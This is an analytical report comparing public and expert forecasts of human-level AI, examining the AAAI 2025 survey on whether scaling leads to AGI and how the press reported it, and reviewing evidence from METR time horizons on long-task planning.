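| All 2,000 respondents | 54% | 70% | 88% |
| 195 with a computing or engineering degree | 50% | 70% | 73% |
| 1,805 without one | 54% | 70% | 88% |

Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using the same method as the 2016 round of the main series. The public's combined forecast was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

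GovAI's 2019 survey is a better comparison than the 2016 survey, which asked researchers about a harder milestone. Zhang and Dafoe asked the public about machines that could do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". GovAI changed "almost all" to "over 90%" and specified the median human paid to do the task. Its researchers forecast 2060, 34 years apart from the public's forecast for nearly the same milestone. The gap is 44 years if we count only the researchers who, like the public, got the fixed-years question.

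If taken literally, the small change in wording made the public's milestone much easier to reach for specialized work. A machine that translated Portuguese badly would still beat the median American adult, who can't translate it at all, but it would lose to the median paid translator. However, few respondents probably read the definition that closely, and the wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than three decades.

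Zhang and Dafoe also think the gap is too large for the definition to explain. They point to a pilot survey from July 2017 in which Americans gave a median probability of 44% by 2027 and 62% by 2037. They describe the pilot as using the definition from the 2016 researcher survey, but the wording they quote requires only that computers be as intelligent as an average person, not that they do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pilot therefore shows that Americans gave early dates for two fairly easy milestones, but not what they would have said about the researchers' harder one.

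Some of the answers may have been guesses. All 2,000 respondents gave probabilities, but 18% chose "I don't know" when Zhang and Dafoe asked whether the technology would be good or bad for humanity. People with no idea how likely something is often answer 50%. If enough of them did so for the shortest period, 10 years, the combined forecast would reach 50% in about 10 years even if no one had thought about the date. The actual median for that period was 54%.

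Respondents with computing or engineering degrees gave somewhat later dates. Their median probability estimate differed from that of other respondents by only four percentage points for 2028 but by 15 points for 2068. They still expected the milestone far sooner than AI researchers did.

The milestone had not arrived by December 2026. AI now proves publishable theorems, but it can't do most paid physical work, such as roofing and nursing, and this is far too much work to be the exception that "almost all" allows. The public's date was too early. An event with a 50% chance of happening by 2026 will often happen later, and the median respondent's 54% was for 2028, but robots would have to improve extraordinarily quickly for machines to reach the milestone in two years.

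The public surveyed in 2018 gave a date of 2026, and the machine learning researchers GovAI surveyed a year later gave 2060. It is too soon to say that the researchers were closer, because the public's date will have been nearer if the milestone arrives before 2043, the midpoint between the two.

### AI with subjective experience

In May 2024, a team led by Noemi Dreksler of GovAI asked AI researchers and the public when an AI system will have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports the forecasts. These are not forecasts of AGI, because an AI could do every human job without having subjective experience, or have it without being able to do those jobs. They are still useful here because the researchers came from much the same conferences as those surveyed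 in the main series, and the public answered the same questions.

The team emailed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Of the 9,407 who received the invitation, 582 (6.2%) took part, less than half the response rate of the main series in 2023. The emails didn't reveal the topic, so an interest in machine consciousness can't explain who started the survey. For the public, the team recruited 838 American adults through an online platform, matching the population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. It excluded twelve who failed an attention check and one who left early, leaving 825 for analysis.

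| Median answer | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that it will never exist | 10% | 25% |

Experts and the public agreed closely. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the groups in the year by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving. The clearest disagreement was that the public gave a significantly higher probability to "never".

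The public's 90% year doesn't fit with this, because someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience can't also think there is a 90% chance that it will by 2075. The people who had to name a year for each probability couldn't answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues warn may have made their dates too early. The public's median of 60% by 2100, from the people who gave probabilities for fixed dates, is more believable.

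Researchers and the public could give the same date for AI with subjective experience and still expect human-level AI at different times. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book, whereas a majority of researchers didn't think it necessary for any ability on the list. Someone who holds the public's view and expects the first AI with subjective experience in 2050 can't consistently expect an AI judge before then, while a researcher who gives the same date but thinks a judge doesn't need subjective experience can expect one in 2035.

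### A panel whose public expects less

The most detailed recent comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has questioned the same people about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. It also had 60 "superforecasters", who had been exceptionally accurate at predicting world events in tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

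LEAP takes more work than the earlier surveys did. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median member of the public spent 29 minutes. For most questions, panelists see background information, the current value of whatever they are forecasting, and the rules for judging the outcome. Experts get $2,000 for a full year, members of the public get $8 per survey, and there are prizes for accuracy.

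The public sample consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in the institute's earlier studies. Murphy and colleagues weight their answers to match the population on age, sex, race, income, education and party, but this can't correct for having too many people who enjoy forecasting.

These are some of the forecasts from 2025. The last row gives averages and the others give medians.

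| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs from drugs discovered with AI, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity or cars by 2040 | 63% | 43% |

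Murphy and colleagues compared the public with experts on 68 forecasts. The public expected significantly less progress than the experts in 71% of them, significantly more in 21%, and about the same in the rest. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, because most questions covered several years and asked for low, middle and high estimates, so they provide less independent evidence than 68 separate questions would.

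The two groups' forecasts also overlap a great deal. Murphy and colleagues report that a random expert is "16% more likely" than chance to expect faster progress than a random member of the public. This means the expert would expect faster progress in about 58 of every 100 such pairs, with ties split evenly.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster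 in 2047.

LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, but only on the assumption that it arrives before 2100. The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. For an expert who gives an 80% chance of arrival by 2100, the overall probability reaches 50% in around 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. That is close to the 2060 date from GovAI's 2019 respondents, though the definitions differ. LEAP's definition is harder to meet in that it sets a higher standard of performance, but easier in that it leaves out physical work.

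The institute's summary doesn't say when the public expects AGI. The nearest comparison is a question about when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert expected this in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037.

The public has also changed its mind less than the experts and superforecasters have. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between experts and the public widened in nine months.

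The next round, in May and June 2026, was about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert saw a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The public's median was 35%. Here too the public expected less to happen, though this isn't a forecast of AI progress, since poorly made AI can also do great harm.

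One result from 2025 goes the other way, on the question in the first three rounds that comes closest to AGI. Panelists considered three scenarios for 2030, including a "rapid" one in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most domains. The public's average answer for the rapid scenario was 26% and the experts' was 23%, a small but statistically clear difference.

The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, so these figures aren't quite probabilities. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should have answered 25% for the rapid scenario. Murphy and colleagues nonetheless presented the experts' 23% as the chance of a rapid scenario. Readers objected, and the Forecasting Research Institute then revised both the report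 and its post *Introducing LEAP*, according to comments on the post.

### Which group has been closer

Only a few of these forecasts can be checked so far, but experts seem to have underestimated short-term progress. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2030. People had solved only one of these seven famous mathematics problems. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in 2026, according to the *Math* page of AIAIAI.FYI.

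The panel's forecasts for software tasks also look low. In the spring 2026 round, panelists predicted the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the public's was 3 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's median forecast and close to the experts'.

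An earlier forecasting tournament had a similar outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts made in 2022 with what had happened by 2025. Language models scored much higher on several benchmarks than participants had expected. Superforecasters, who have good records of predicting world events, underestimated AI by more than the experts did.

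The public's recent forecasts have therefore underestimated the pace of AI progress, while its 2018 forecasts overestimated it. Both errors are possible because scores on a software benchmark can rise quickly while robots still can't do a nurse's job.

### Possible reasons for the gap and its reversal

Experts and the public may differ because people who know more about the technology respond more to the state of the field, which had many obvious failings in 2018 and was improving very quickly by 2025. There is some evidence that knowledge made people more cautious in 2018, since Americans with computing or engineering degrees gave later dates than other Americans. But in LEAP, the people who know more expect faster progress.

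Technical knowledge in particular doesn't seem to matter much to forecasts within LEAP. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave such similar forecasts that only 7.8% of the comparisons between them were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups are small enough, though, that the comparisons could miss moderate differences. Economists presumably know much less than computer scientists about how to train a language model, but all of these experts follow AI for a living.

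The public may also expect less progress than experts because some people answered carelessly. A member of the public who earns $8 has less reason to think hard than an expert who earns $167 per survey. Murphy and colleagues tested this by comparing members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who hadn't. Neither group consistently expected more progress, so low effort or poor understanding probably doesn't explain why the public expects less.

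Hopes and fears don't explain the reversal either. The public was less hopeful than experts in both periods, but its 2018 forecasts were earlier than the experts' and its 2026 forecasts were mostly later. In 2018, Americans expected high-level machine intelligence soon, although 34% expected it to be harmful on balance and only a little more than a quarter expected it to be good. In the spring of 2026, 42% of LEAP's public participants expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

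Media exposure could account for part of Walsh's result, since every reader had just seen an article about AI winning at poker. Walsh had no comparison group of readers who hadn't seen it, so the size of the effect is unknown. The reversal is harder to explain this way. News about AI was far more common in 2025 than in 2018, and if it simply made people expect human-level machines sooner, the public should have become even more optimistic. Many people now use chatbots and see their mistakes, which may affect their expectations more than headlines do.

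The choice of experts matters more. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, many of whom came from AGI conferences, gave 2022 for a 10% chance and 2040 for a 50% chance. Walsh points out that these dates are closer to those given by the readers he surveyed, 2026 and 2039, than to those given by his AI and robotics experts. If he had surveyed people at an AGI conference, he might have found no gap between experts and readers. The heads of AI companies expect human-level AI even sooner. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, which is about when the American public in 2018 expected it.

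LEAP's experts are a different mixture from the conference authors surveyed earlier. Of the LEAP experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight to correct for their overrepresentation, the results hardly changed. This and the similarity between the four kinds of expert make it unlikely that the reversal is due mainly to who was on the panel.

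In the main series, researchers' date for AI that can do all tasks moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, but this can't have produced the reversal by itself. In 2018, the public expected machines to do almost all economically relevant tasks by 2026. In 2026, it expected to wait until 2037 for AI that can reliably do a day's programming. Either the public has become much more skeptical or the two sets of answers aren't comparable.

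The form of the question is a good reason to think they aren't. In 2018 respondents had to estimate the probability of a remote and very general event, with no figure to start from. In LEAP they usually saw a current value, and people who know little about a topic tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. The question about work hours, for example, gave a figure of 2%, and the public answered 10% while the experts answered 18%.

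The answers about the rapid scenario fit this explanation well. The question gave no current value, and someone with no opinion would probably have split 100% equally among the three scenarios, giving each 33%. The public's 26% is closer to that than the experts' 23%. However, the question about a major AI-driven harm gave no similar percentage to start from, and someone with no opinion might have answered 50%. The public answered 35%, well below both that and the experts' 62%, so some of its skepticism about AI is probably real.

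Asking a new representative sample Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 question would distinguish between the two explanations. If Americans again gave AI about a 50% chance of reaching the milestone within ten years, the reversal would be mostly due to how LEAP asks its questions.

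## The 2025 AAAI survey on scaling and AGI

AAAI's March 2025 survey asked researchers how AGI might be reached, but not when. Of those who answered, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Several news outlets made the stronger claim that most AI researchers consider the industry's approach a dead end. They also cited 475 respondents, but probably fewer people answered the scaling question.

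### How AAAI produced the report

AAAI publishes AI research and runs one of the field's largest conferences. About 10,000 people attended in 2026, according to Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026), an interview with AAAI's executive director, Meredith Ellison. The survey was part of a larger project led by Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher and AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025. Rossi chose a panel of 24 experienced AI researchers. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly through monthly calls, and met for a full day in January. Rossi announced their report at AAAI's 2025 conference, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

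The report, *Future of AI Research*, has 17 chapters on topics from reasoning and hardware to geopolitics, and one is about AGI. AAAI (2025) lists 25 panel members, counting Rossi, and 15 other people who helped with particular chapters. The three who helped with the AGI chapter were the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Peter Norvig of Google and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft. One panel member, Oren Etzioni, had polled AAAI's fellows about superintelligence in 2016.

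Each chapter sets out the panel's own views on a topic and briefly summarizes what survey respondents thought about it. Readers can easily confuse the two. The panel gave technical reasons for doubting that scaling is enough, but these come from a few dozen people at most, and nobody knows how many of the 475 respondents share them.

Ellison told Association Adviser that the timing felt right because AI was in the news again and AAAI could show how much research remained to be done. A research society would naturally believe this, but AAAI also has a stake in whether scaling is enough to reach AGI, because its members would have much less to discover if it were.

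Other academics have made a similar case. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) aims to correct the idea that "AI is done, except for the scaling" and argues for research programs that explore alternatives. Company leaders have an incentive to argue the opposite. In *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*, Barfield (2025) reports that Kristian Kersting, an AAAI fellow in Germany, said businesses had made big investments "and they have to pay off".

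### Who answered the survey

Rossi writes that the panel wanted the opinion of "the entire AAAI community". AAAI staff prepared and sent out the survey, and 475 people responded. About 20% were students. The main affiliation was academia for 67% and corporate research for 19%. Of the respondents, 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe.

AAAI does not say how it recruited the respondents or how many people it invited. Jensen and colleagues refer to the respondents as AAAI members, so AAAI probably recruited them from its membership list. The response rate is unknown but may have been low. If AAAI invited 5,000 people, for example, fewer than 10% responded.

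A low response rate would not be unusual for this kind of survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey from the summer of 2024 and gives the details that AAAI leaves out. The researchers collected the names of 165,226 people who had recently posted AI papers on a large preprint site, picked 99,516 at random, and emailed each an invitation and two reminders, with no offer of payment. About 7.6% started the questionnaire and 5.3% finished it, and the final analysis used 4,260 responses.

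The comparison also shows that AAAI's respondents differed geographically from AI researchers in general. More than half of them were in North America, while only a quarter of the larger survey's respondents worked in the United States. Both groups were mostly academic, with 77% of the larger survey's respondents working at universities or research organizations.

Academics may be more skeptical about scaling than people in industry. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on AI's future at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join companies betting on them. If so, a survey with more industry researchers would have found less doubt about scaling.

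AAAI's published results don't break the 76% down by employer, but a rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose corporate researchers made up 19% of those who answered the question, and only half of them doubted scaling. Then 82% of the other respondents must have doubted it, and a sample split evenly between the two groups would give 66%, still a clear majority. An even split would eliminate the majority only if corporate researchers disagreed almost completely with everyone else.

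The answers are also getting old. AAAI doesn't give the survey's dates, but it must have closed before the report came out in March 2025. Since then AAAI seems to have continued the project with discussions instead of another survey. Rossi moderated a video panel on AGI with Holger Hoos, Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell, all members of the original panel, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). In May 2026 Ellison said AAAI planned to add chapters to the report in the coming months.

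### How many people answered the AGI questions

Respondents chose which of the 17 topics to answer questions about, so each result comes from fewer than 475 people. AAAI reports the share of respondents who chose a topic for only some of the 17. For two others, the percentages are precise enough to work out how many people answered. In the chapter on AI agents, for example, 68.86% of respondents saw potential in one use of multi-agent systems and 54.49% in another. Those figures match 115 and 91 people out of 167, and nearly all the chapter's other results fit the same total.

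| Topic | Share of the 475 who answered | Approximate number | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Slightly over 55% | 260 | Stated by AAAI |
| AI agents | 35% | 167 | Worked out from percentages |
| Ethics and safety | 34% | 160 | Worked out from percentages |
| Embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot) | 31% | 147 | Stated by AAAI |
| AGI | Not given | Not given | |

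If between 31% and 55% of respondents answered the AGI questions, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people, or 24% to 42% of everyone who took the survey. The true number could be higher, because AGI was so much in the news that it may have attracted more people than the other topics.

Self-selection is a bigger problem for the 76% result than the small number of respondents. Respondents chose to take the survey and then chose the topic, and 79% of those who chose reasoning considered it relevant to their own research. The chapter on embodied AI warns readers to keep this bias in mind, since only about a third of respondents answered its questions. With a random sample of 150 people, a result of 76% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, which would still leave a large majority.

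It isn't clear which way this would bias the AGI answers, because people who want to build AGI and people tired of hearing about it both had a reason to choose the topic.

### What the scaling result leaves out

AAAI summarized the answers to the scaling question in one sentence and quoted only a few words of the question. O'Donovan and colleagues repeat those words in reporting that 76% of respondents rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

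The sentence combines "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so readers can't tell how many respondents had nearly ruled scaling out and how many only doubted it would work. The summary also doesn't include the other 24%'s answers. They may all have thought scaling was likely to work, or many of them may have been undecided.

"Unlikely" has no fixed numerical meaning either. Suppose the 76% who called success unlikely would on average have given scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI, and the rest would have given it 70%. The average for the whole group would be 32%, which might be high enough to persuade a company to spend heavily on scaling.

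The published wording also has no time limit, so one respondent may have considered what scaling could do by 2030 and another what it could do by 2100. The missing time limit also makes it unclear why some respondents answered "unlikely". Some may have believed that larger models of the current kind could never reach AGI, while others may have believed that they could, but that money, chips or data would run out first.

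The survey's biggest gap is that it doesn't define AGI. Rossi acknowledges the problem in an interview with Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*: "Different people mean different things when they talk about AGI." Respondents may have disagreed especially about whether AGI must do physical work. Of the people who answered the questions on embodied AI, 75% agreed that having a body is important for the future of AI research. Anyone who expects AGI to need a body would probably doubt that more text and computing power could produce it.

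"Current AI approaches" can also mean several things. The phrase includes more than language models, since the report's chapter on reasoning treats logic solvers and probabilistic models as important parts of today's AI. When the survey ran, companies had just begun to release reasoning models, which use extra computing power to work through a problem before answering. Some respondents may have counted these as a current approach that companies could scale up, and others as the kind of new method needed because scaling wasn't enough.

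AAAI's published survey results on AGI don't show that respondents thought it was impossible, and they include no estimate of when or whether it will arrive. The panel's chapter on embodied AI, chaired by Alan Mackworth, finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building robots and other embodied agents that perform at human level or beyond. It adds that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks.

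### Other answers about AGI

AAAI asked at least three more questions about AGI, all about what researchers *should* do. In the first, O'Donovan and colleagues report, 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. The figures add up to 100%, so respondents probably had to pick one. Few people would openly favor an unacceptable level of risk, and someone who wants to build AGI carefully would have agreed with both options, so the 77% isn't evidence that most researchers oppose building AGI.

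The second question was about halting research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70% opposed a pause lasting until safety mechanisms were in place. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, which seems to describe the same survey, mentions a smaller group that wanted to halt AGI research until there were methods for *fully controlling* such systems. That condition is much stricter. Full control might never be possible, so the halt could be permanent, and a researcher could reject it but accept a shorter pause to put basic safeguards in place. If RTInsights has the condition right, we can infer little from the 70% about support for milder measures.

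This may partly explain why the November 2026 survey, in which most AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development, seems to show the opposite. Slowing down is a much smaller step than halting until full control is possible, and those researchers had also seen another year and a half of progress.

The Decoder reports that, on the third question, 82% wanted AGI systems built by private companies to be under public control, which could mean anything from strict regulation to government ownership. If the same people answered both this question and the one about a halt, which 70% opposed, then at least 52% both opposed the halt and wanted public control (70 + 82 − 100). The most common position among those who chose this topic would then be to let the research continue but not leave its results entirely to companies.

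AAAI's report similarly describes the responses as "cautious yet forward-moving" and says that researchers prefer responsible, collaborative development to a race toward AGI, according to a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*. This conclusion goes slightly beyond what the survey supports, because the 77% comes from a question that made the cautious option hard to refuse.

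Although 76% of respondents thought current methods were unlikely to produce AGI, 82% wanted it to be under public control. These views are compatible, because people can have a view on how to govern a technology without expecting it soon, and some may have expected AGI to come from other methods. Doubts about scaling may also explain some of the opposition to a halt, because people who think current research isn't leading to AGI have less reason to fear that research. To test this, AAAI would have to publish how individual respondents answered the questions on scaling and a halt.

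### How much symbolic AI human-level reasoning would need

The survey has one result on what current methods might be missing. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, such as logical statements, and draws conclusions from them step by step. A neural network learns patterns from data and stores them as millions or billions of numbers. Respondents who chose the topic of reasoning estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that AI would need for human-level reasoning, and 61.8% of them put it at 50% or more.

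AAAI gives enough detail to split the answers into three groups.

| Minimum share of symbolic techniques | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | 38.2% |
| 50%, or possibly a little more | 37.0% |
| 75% or more | 24.8% |

Since there were no answers between 25% and 50%, respondents probably chose from fixed options such as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. If so, the most common answer may have been the middle of the scale, which people also tend to choose when they have no firm opinion. There is a majority only if the respondents who answered 50% are counted with the supporters of symbolic AI. It would be just as accurate to report that about 75% of respondents put the minimum at 50% or below.

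It is also unclear what the percentage measures. For example, a language model might write a proof and send it to a proof checker, which is a symbolic program. The checker might use a tiny part of the computing power but catch every mistake. A respondent could call that system 1% symbolic or 50%, depending on what they took the percentage to measure.

Their other answers suggest that many of these respondents didn't think of reasoning as mainly formal. Only 23.7% thought that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and 37.4% thought that it must guarantee correct results. The panel members who wrote the chapter were disappointed and suggested doing more to explain the importance and success of formal methods. They saw a recent focus on informal, merely plausible reasoning, which they thought was probably due to generative AI.

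The Decoder overstates the result by calling it a "strong consensus" among researchers. The 61.8% is about 160 people, a third of those who took the survey, and most of them had chosen the topic because they work on something related to it. Human-level reasoning is also only part of what most people mean by AGI, so the result isn't an estimate of how much symbolic AI an AGI would need.

Respondents agreed more about combining methods. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 76.9% rated integrating learning with reasoning as very important (6 or 7 out of 7). Those who answered the questions on factual accuracy most often wanted research on new neural network architectures, which 73% rated important or very important. The two groups chose different topics and may have had different views, but neither result suggests that researchers wanted to abandon neural networks.

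### How the press reported the survey

AAAI's report presented the 76% as a sign of doubt about whether current machine learning paradigms are sufficient for general intelligence, which goes slightly beyond the question. Some of these respondents may have thought that machine learning could reach general intelligence with new ideas but not with scaling alone. News coverage then changed the claim further, in different ways.

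Two of the strongest versions are the headlines *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* (Live Science) and *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End* (Landymore). This table compares five articles with the survey.

| | What researchers doubted | How strongly | What AGI means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI survey | Scaling up current AI approaches | "Unlikely" or "very unlikely" | No definition given |
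| Barfield | Scaling up current approaches | Unlikely | Human-level or better intelligence |
| The Decoder | Language models in the headline, existing AI systems in the text | Unlikely | No definition given |
| Gizmodo | Scaling up current approaches | Will not be sufficient; "wrong path" in the headline | Learning and interpreting information as a human would |
| Landymore | Scaling up current approaches | Unlikely, then "dead end" | Matching or surpassing human cognition |
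| Live Science | Scaling up large language models | Unlikely, then "dead end" | Learning as well as humans or better |

Live Science replaced the survey's phrase "current AI approaches" with "large language models", but its claim probably still follows from the result. Language models are one of the current approaches, so anyone who thinks that scaling up all of them together is unlikely to produce AGI should think the same about language models alone. Many respondents may also have been thinking mainly of language models.

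The change is still misleading because it suggests that researchers had singled out one technology and preferred another existing one. The question, at least as AAAI quoted it, was about all current approaches. Barfield stays close to AAAI's wording but presents the result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. The survey supports that statement, but not necessarily LeCun's reasons for it.

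Replacing "unlikely" with "dead end" is a bigger distortion, because an approach that falls short of AGI could still be extended to reach it. Researchers who want to combine large neural networks with symbolic reasoning expect to keep the networks, and perhaps to make them larger. Among those who answered the questions on AI agents, 51.5% considered systems made of several language models essential for sustainable AI.

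The headlines about money also go beyond the survey. The scaling question, as AAAI quoted it, doesn't mention companies or investment, and a company can earn a great deal from better language models without reaching AGI. Thomas Dietterich, a member of the panel, told Live Science that many of today's start-ups would probably fail but that some were likely to be "wildly successful".

Live Science also doesn't clearly distinguish the panel from the respondents. It attributes arguments about the limits of current models to "the survey experts" and to some of the respondents, but it quotes only Dietterich and Stuart Russell, who both helped write the report. Landymore likewise places the survey result next to Russell's view that the benefits of conventional scaling had plateaued, so readers could easily assume that 475 people had agreed with Russell. Gizmodo goes further and describes the whole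 group as "a panel of hundreds" of researchers.

Brodsky, writing for IBM's website, reports that most of the surveyed researchers consider deep learning alone insufficient and want AI to include structured reasoning and a better grasp of cause and effect. The article combines the scaling result with the answers on symbolic AI, although different groups may have answered the two questions. IBM, where Rossi works, is developing hybrid systems of this kind, according to the article.

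Several outlets paired the 76% with the survey's finding that 79% of respondents thought public perceptions of AI's abilities did not match reality. Live Science presents this as a further sign of disappointment with scaling. According to Gizmodo, 90% thought the mismatch was holding back research, and 74% of those thought hype was driving the direction of research, so clearly many respondents did think people expected too much. But the 79% may also include respondents who thought people underestimated AI. Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that most of the public and most scientists, including AI researchers, underestimate the best AI systems because their perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology.

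## Why researchers doubted scaling, and what has tested those doubts

The AAAI panel's report gave technical reasons for doubting that scaling would lead to AGI. It said that current systems lacked, or had only in part, long-term planning, continual learning, structured episodic memory, causal reasoning, interaction with the physical world, and reasoning with guarantees. Since March 2025, AI has become far better at mathematics and at long software tasks, which weakens the doubts about planning and reasoning. There is much less sign of progress in learning from experience. Whether this evidence counts against the 76% who doubted scaling depends largely on which methods count as scaling.

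The argument for scaling starts from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers train it with more computing power and data. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. To predict the last line of a proof, for example, a model must have learned some mathematics. People who expect scaling to work think missing abilities will appear as the error falls, just as translation and programming did.

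Doubters answer that no law connects a given level of prediction error to a given ability. Returns also diminish. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute removed 20% of the avoidable error, halving that error would take about 1,300 times as much compute. And if an ability is missing because of how these systems work, a larger system of the same kind will lack it too.

### Planning over long tasks

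Long-term planning means breaking a large goal into steps, carrying them out in a sensible order and changing the plan when something goes wrong. One reason to doubt that language models can do this is that small errors add up. An agent (an AI system that works through a task on its own) might get each step right 99% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the task, that agent would finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

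The same arithmetic also supports the reply. At 99% reliability per step, the agent has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task, so a small gain in reliability makes tasks ten times as long feasible. An agent that detects and corrects its own mistakes can finish even longer tasks.

METR measures this ability by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, roughly eight times as long.

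Faisal puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase per year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* had found the same pace in early 2026. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on tasks it attempts, took up a sizable share of spending on compute. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could make these horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time is more reliable, since it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Early growth in the horizon was therefore easier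 than it looked, but this finding doesn't cover growth beyond five hours.

A more serious limitation is that a computer can check the results of most of METR's original tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when success is quick and easy to check, so it has helped much more with code than with choosing a research direction.

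Data from inside AI companies are also less impressive than METR's chart. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company's figures showed that, without help, agents completed only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The announcement and the later figures are compatible if the "intern" can do some tasks of several days but fails at many shorter ones.

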